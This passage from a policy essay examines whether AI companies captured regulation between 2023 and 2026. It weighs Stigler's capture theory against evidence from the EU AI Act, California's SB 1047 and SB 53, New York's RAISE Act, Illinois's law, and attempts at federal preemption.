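The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation, or about rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. These outcomes are closer to corrosive capture than to the entry barriers Stigler predicted.

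Such interviews are good at producing a list of things to investigate but poor at establishing how much each one matters. An expert who names agenda-setting may have watched it happen, or may have read about it in the same article as the other fourteen experts. Effective influence might also escape notice, in which case the least successful methods would get the most mentions. The interviews predate the super PACs, so the ranking may be out of date.

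Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media coverage, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases.

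The most common kind was what the researchers call narrative capture, especially the claim that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. The second most common was "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The researchers also describe large political donations, officials who own shares in companies they regulate, and retaliation against whistleblowers.

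Much of this would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, so the study is more useful as a catalogue of behaviour than as a count of captured rules. An executive who complains about red tape is expressing an opinion, which may be right, and the coding includes the complaint even if no official acted on it. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books may have broken the law without influencing how anyone wrote or enforced it.

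The number 249 also depends on the choice of articles. All four events drew many lobbyists, and journalists went there looking for conflict. An ordinary month, in which officials wrote a rule without incident, would have produced fewer cases and probably fewer articles. The researchers did not set out to count the times companies lobbied and lost. Finding 500 cases in 200 articles would not mean that capture had doubled.

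### What companies put in writing

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider comments before finalising it. Some scholars fear that companies exploit this process by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer, a tactic the legal scholar Wendy Wagner named information capture. Tran and colleagues looked for this tactic in comments on AI and found that businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations.

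The researchers started with 13,698 comments sent to ten agencies. They discarded the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and made some further exclusions, which left 2,664 to analyse. They used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and proposals.

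A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities and civil society groups cited well over twice as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Trade associations also had more than three times as many expected legal citations per comment as individual companies. This suggests that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal arguments to their associations.

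The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other organisations in how often they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight organisations of various kinds, including 13 civil society groups, made 55 per cent of all self-citations. Of the businesses' self-citations, 64 per cent were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed.

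Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture, which is reasonable but narrow. Adjusting for length removes part of Wagner's concern, which was sheer volume. Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. Citations are also a poor measure of private knowledge. If a developer uses its own unpublished records to tell an agency that a proposed test would take six months, it cites nothing and officials cannot check the claim.

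The study does not measure success, because many of the proposals had not led to rules. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues, reviewing this research, report that work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, whereas earlier studies had found little. They also describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned well-resourced groups' comments only to reject them, apparently to protect the rule in court. Counting mentions would therefore exaggerate those groups' influence.

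### Following the text

Drafts and amendments come closer to showing influence, because they reveal what changed and when. For each clause of a bill, a researcher would record the original wording, what each company and public group asked for, the date of each request and the final wording.

Suppose companies ask legislators to weaken 40 of a bill's 100 clauses. Legislators weaken 20 of those 40 and six of the other 60, so the clauses that companies objected to were five times as likely to be weakened (50 per cent against 10). If public groups asked legislators to strengthen 40 clauses and succeeded with only four, the suspicion of capture would grow.

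It would still be only a suspicion, because the companies may have objected to badly drafted clauses that a careful legislator would have changed anyway. If a sponsor announced a change before the companies asked for it, their letter can't have caused it. If the new wording copies a company's letter, as some amendments to the GDPR did, the match is probably not chance. Even then, somebody has to show that the new wording served the public less well.

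Recording each company's requests separately would also account for disagreements within the industry. If Anthropic and Leading the Future's backers asked for opposite changes, the outcome is evidence of which was stronger. It is much better evidence about capture when every company asked for the same change and every public group opposed it. Researchers can already do some of this work on the American bills, since committees publish analyses and lists of supporters, but companies often make their most important requests in private meetings.

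### Disclosure and public expertise

Several proposed remedies would make influence easier to measure as well as resist. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger transparency and ethics requirements, better access for civil society, procedural safeguards, independent funding for AI research, and more technical expertise in government and civil society. Drawing on the campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies, Birhane and colleagues suggest binding rules for contacts between government and industry, meant to separate public from private interests.

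The easiest improvement would be to require companies to state in their lobbying reports which side they took on each bill and roughly how much they spent on it. Researchers could then separate Meta's lobbying on AI from its other lobbying. Requiring officials to publish the written proposals they receive would help more, because researchers could compare what companies requested with the final text. Companies would then make some requests by phone, and a rule that covered every call would be hard to enforce. A different objection applies to naming the donors to groups such as Build American AI and Public First Action, because people who support an unpopular cause may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

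Disclosure would do little about epistemic capture, in which officials sincerely believe a one-sided account. Knowing who said a test takes six months doesn't help an official who can't tell whether that is true. The remedy is to employ people who can run the test. Governments have to compete with AI companies for these people, and some will later leave for those companies. But while they are in public service, they can use what they learn there to expose false claims, and a government that employs several of them depends less on any one.

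## Did AI companies get the laws they wanted? Bills from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress for AI licences, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included them, but Congress never enacted it. This is only weak evidence against Stigler's theory, because it was one request from two companies to a Congress that passes few laws of any kind. Later bills are a better test because companies wrote letters about them and legislators amended them, so the requests can be compared with the results.

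### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI wanted to avoid strict requirements on the models themselves. According to a June 2023 report in Time magazine, the company told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, one of its early models, was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, Altman asked American senators for a licensing agency.

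After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed the debate, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on the developers of these models. The final agreement kept these duties despite the French, German and Italian resistance described earlier. The companies failed to avoid binding duties, which was the main question, but they did get exemptions for open models.

AI companies may do better through delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported in spring 2026 that EU countries had failed to agree on changes to the Act and would resume talks the next month. A postponement would mainly help companies that sell or use systems such as hiring software, since the duties on general-purpose models already applied.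 Most of the experts writing the late standards came from industry, but nobody has produced evidence that they delayed the work on purpose.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was much more demanding than the law California eventually adopted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the June 2024 version, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train such a model, and both cloud companies and developers would have had to publish uniform prices.

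From 2028 a developer would also have needed a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing a model. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The committee denied that this was a licensing regime, as did Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) in *Letter to CA state leadership*, which supported the bill. They were right that no official would have granted permission. But a compulsory certificate can keep a company off the market much as a licence can, even if an outside auditor issues it.

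Leading developers that wanted entry control therefore had provisions to defend, but the most cooperative of them asked legislators to remove those provisions. In July Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division and the rules on prices and cloud customers. It also wanted the state to enforce little more, before any harm occurred, than a requirement that companies publish a safety plan, follow it and describe it honestly. In exchange, it proposed that a poor safety plan count against a developer in court after a catastrophe.

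Legislators adopted many of these changes. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom in a second letter, on 21 August, that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then trying to catch up with the leaders, said that California should probably pass it.

On the day of Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. It argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with objections, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto.

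Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The message also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and in 2025 Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. Unlike SB 1047, the new bill did not ban the release of dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. It also left out liability for harm, a change Wiener advertised on social media, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Wiener's office said the bill turned companies'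 voluntary commitments into law.

In July the committee (2025) added a requirement for yearly outside audits to the bill. In early September legislators removed the audit requirement and made the other cuts described earlier. According to the committee's September analysis, they also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they had caused harm, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and took away cities' power to regulate frontier models.

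OpenAI had instead urged Newsom to treat a developer as obeying California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with the federal testing centre, so the proposal would have excused it from the state's rules almost immediately. The final law gives much less, letting a state office accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

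Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. It said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would remove the competitive incentive to disclose less. It also wanted future rules to require more detail about safety tests.

Other companies' positions were harder to determine. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that trade groups asked Newsom to veto the bill, while some of their members welcomed the law. One of these groups was the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill*. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called the law "a positive step", Fortune (2025) reported. Counting only Meta's own statements would have missed the opposition from its trade group.

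### Was the change from SB 1047 to SB 53 capture?

To show capture, Carpenter and Moss require an account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and caused much of it. No other AI bill has left as much of the evidence they require.

The expert report is the most usable account of the public interest. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047, so the panel wasn't chosen to favor strict rules. Bommasani and colleagues call whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations key instruments, although they don't endorse a particular bill. An opponent could challenge their view with evidence, for instance by showing that auditors of frontier models rarely find anything. Carpenter and Moss require that an account of the public interest be open to such a challenge.

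Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the experts hardly discussed liability, so by this measure its loss doesn't count as a shift. The loss of audits does, and so does the narrowing of whistleblower protection to employees responsible for safety risks. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that the experts had recommended covering contractors and third parties, and that laws on aviation, cars and railways cover contractors.

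The newspaper's further claim that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred goes too far. By the committee's account, an employee in a safety role may also report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But an employee who warned of an accident that might kill 20 people would have no protection under SB 53 unless the company had broken the law.

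There is good evidence that companies tried to influence the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Readers can also use Anthropic's 2024 letters to trace some requests from one bill to the next.

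| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another agency got some of its powers | Yes |
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Yes | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | Yes |
| Remove contractors from whistleblower protection | No | Yes |
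| Make a poor safety plan count against a developer after a catastrophe | Yes | **No** |

SB 53 matches five of these six requests. The one that failed would have increased developers' legal risk. This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes, since other companies wanted some of them too.

The committee officially stated that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", which is evidence of causation that researchers seldom get. Every opponent the committee names is a business group. The available evidence doesn't show who asked for each cut. The Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct messages to Wiener and his staff, and Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details.

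The September cuts therefore come close to meeting the standard for corrosive capture, at least on audits and whistleblowers. The capture looks weak, because by the experts' reasoning California is better off with SB 53 than with no law. Wiener could still defend the cuts. Suppose a bill with audits was worth 100 points to the public and had a 40 per cent chance of becoming law, while a bill without them was worth 60 points and had a 90 per cent chance. The expected value is 40 points with audits and 54 without, so a legislator who cared only about the public would have dropped the audits. This defence is weaker if Newsom was likely to veto audits only because the industry disliked them.

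The evidence on the veto is weaker. The industry opposed SB 1047 loudly, but Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress also opposed it, and nobody can observe Newsom's reasons. The law he signed a year later counts against his explanation. He had complained that SB 1047 left out small, specialised models, but the later law also leaves them out and adds a revenue threshold.

### New York and Illinois

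New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California acted. The bill as passed banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future then lobbied Governor Hochul to bring the act into line with California's SB 53. Citing City & State New York, it says that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced their whole bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's text.

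The sponsors, Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, resisted. The final law keeps their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office that can make rules, but otherwise it is close to SB 53. Companies had specified the text they wanted, and they got most of it. Hochul may have had her own reasons for matching California, such as saving companies from duplicate paperwork. Even so, OpenAI was now promoting a California law that it had never endorsed as a bill and that was weaker than the New York bill awaiting Hochul's decision.

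*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2026 strategy of "reverse federalism", Lehane's plan for large states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Politico, which published the story, called these laws "the industry can live with". OpenAI next targeted Illinois, where it endorsed SB 315, a bill that required audits, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*. The bill became law in July 2026.

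Among the state laws, the Illinois law is the best candidate for acquired regulation, because OpenAI asked for it and got it. But OpenAI may have gained from having state laws match rather than from keeping rivals out. If 20 states passed different laws that each cost $2 million a year to obey, a developer would pay $40 million a year. If the laws matched, it might pay $5 million, and every covered developer, including OpenAI's competitors, would save the same $35 million. It is also hard to argue that the public lost, because the law is stricter than California's. OpenAI may have accepted audits to avoid something worse, such as liability.

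### Attempts to override the states

Much of the industry wanted a single federal law to replace state laws. OpenAI asked for relief from state rules in its March 2025 submission to the White House. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

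Stigler expected industries to win when their opponents are scattered and ill-informed. Here the opponents included governors and state attorneys general, who were well organised and defending their own powers. His account of politics can therefore explain the defeat, although he probably would not have predicted such a lopsided vote.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet, the San Francisco Public Press reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the effect depends on the courts and on how much states need the money. By spring the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI Act. Transformer also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration was trying to stop AI bills in six Republican states.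 Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has signalled that it may treat it as deception when a company steers a model's answers without disclosing it, even to obey a state law.

A Democrat withdrew his support for Representative Jay Obernolte's proposal to override state laws in April 2026 because he thought its federal standards were too weak to justify replacing state ones. Obernolte produced a draft with another Democrat, Lori Trahan, in June, but Mintz reported that opposition to overriding state laws had stalled it by August.

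OpenAI's proposals changed over the same period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says that the company's June blueprint would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, went further in September by asking for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. It may have become more worried about the danger, but the failure of preemption also gave it a commercial reason to change, since it could no longer expect to avoid rules altogether.

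### Autumn 2026

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, The Straits Times reported. Amodei wanted government help to arrange the slowdown, and Stigler's theory suggests that the heads of four leading developers, a small and rich group, should have had a good chance of getting it. But Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". He may not have believed the warnings, and the wider industry was also divided, since Nvidia opposed the idea.

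Some people without an obvious commercial motive did believe them. Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, saying AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said much the same two days after Amodei's call. Employees who resign over a danger gain nothing from a rule that protects their old employer. They may be wrong about the danger, but their warnings make it less plausible that the companies invented it to get regulation.

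Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate on 16 September, asking for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that lets states go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules a week earlier, so the remaining disagreement was largely about who would write them and whether states could add to them. In Yandle's terms, the organisations were "Baptists", who support regulation on principle, and they wanted to stop the "bootleggers", the companies that could profit from it, from writing the law. The signatories included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, a bill Anthropic also supported.

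That alliance weakened further after the midterm elections. On 12 November Public Citizen, which had signed the Senate letter, joined other nonprofits in a lawsuit to stop the largest developers from building more advanced models, according to Claims Journal. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047 and also signed the letter, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December.

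### Officials against companies

Some government action in 2026 hurt leading developers, and they did not support it. In April the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. No law gave the White House that power. Transformer quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

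Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

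Rivals stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Transformer reports that Google accepted Pentagon terms allowing "any lawful governmental purpose", as OpenAI and xAI already had. But there is no evidence that any of them asked for the designation, and inferring its purpose from who benefited would mean ignoring the government's open quarrel with Anthropic. Stigler's exception for politically weak industries doesn't fit well either, since Anthropic was spending millions on lobbying.

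In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The investigation has no findings yet, so it's unclear whether this is ordinary public-interest enforcement or political pressure.

### Scoring the record

The table rates how well four explanations fit each outcome. The ratings are judgements, and another reader could fairly move several by one step. The FTC's investigation is too recent to include.

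| Outcome | Industry acquired it | Industry blocked or weakened it | Rival firms bargained | Public interest prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Poor | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| California's SB 53 | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial |
| New York's RAISE Act | Poor | Good | Poor | Partial |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Partial | Poor | Partial | Good |
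| Failure of federal preemption, 2025–26 | Poor | Poor | Partial | Partial |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Acquisition, Stigler's main claim, fits no outcome well. Weakening fits three, all state bills on which companies lobbied a governor or a bill's sponsor. The cases aren't independent, since New York copied California and Illinois copied both. The selection also favours visible disputes, because a bill that companies quietly stopped before its first hearing would belong in the second column but would not appear in the table.

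### What would count against the theory

Critics have read Anthropic's support for SB 53 as a bid for protection from competitors and OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 as self-interest. Both readings may be right. But if both support and opposition count as signs that a company is seeking an advantage, its position is not evidence for Stigler's theory. For example, if a company that wanted protection and a company that sincerely feared disaster would each endorse a bill 70 per cent of the time, an endorsement would give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

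AI companies know that their support for regulation can look self-interested. Amodei told KQED, in *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that he liked SB 53 partly because it distinguished large companies from small ones, and that Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". A determined critic could argue that such statements hide an attempt to do just that.

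Specific predictions make the theory testable. In 2025 the policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down", as Transformer reported. His claim was useful because it could be proved wrong, and OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits is evidence against it. Brundage could reply that OpenAI changed its aim after preemption failed, but that would be a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

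Several possible observations would damage the claim that leading developers seek barriers to entry:

- They ask legislators to exempt challengers. Anthropic did so in 2024, when it proposed letting officials raise SB 1047's thresholds but not lower them, and OpenAI did so in 2025, when it asked Newsom to exempt small developers.
- They ask for a duty that falls mainly on themselves. Anthropic's proposal on liability is an example, since it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.
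- A developer goes on supporting a rule after losing its technical lead, when the rule would protect others.
- A united industry keeps losing on obscure clauses that voters never hear about. In California it mostly won on these.

The first two have already happened, which is evidence against the entry-barrier version of the theory. It isn't decisive, because a company might offer an exemption to win allies among startups that would never have threatened it. Neither observation is evidence against the claim that companies weaken the rules they face.

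Share prices could provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's stated motives. In an event study, researchers compare a company's shares with the rest of the market on the day of surprising political news. If the leading AI companies' shares had fallen when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, that would suggest investors had expected the bill to protect those companies. The letters, committee analyses and press accounts of these bills mention no such study. One would have been hard to do because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, and the effect on a very large company would have been too small to detect. For a company worth $2 trillion, a veto that saved $1 billion in future costs would raise the share price by 0.05 per cent, while ordinary daily movements are 1 per cent or more. The method would work better on listed companies that earn most of their money from AI models.
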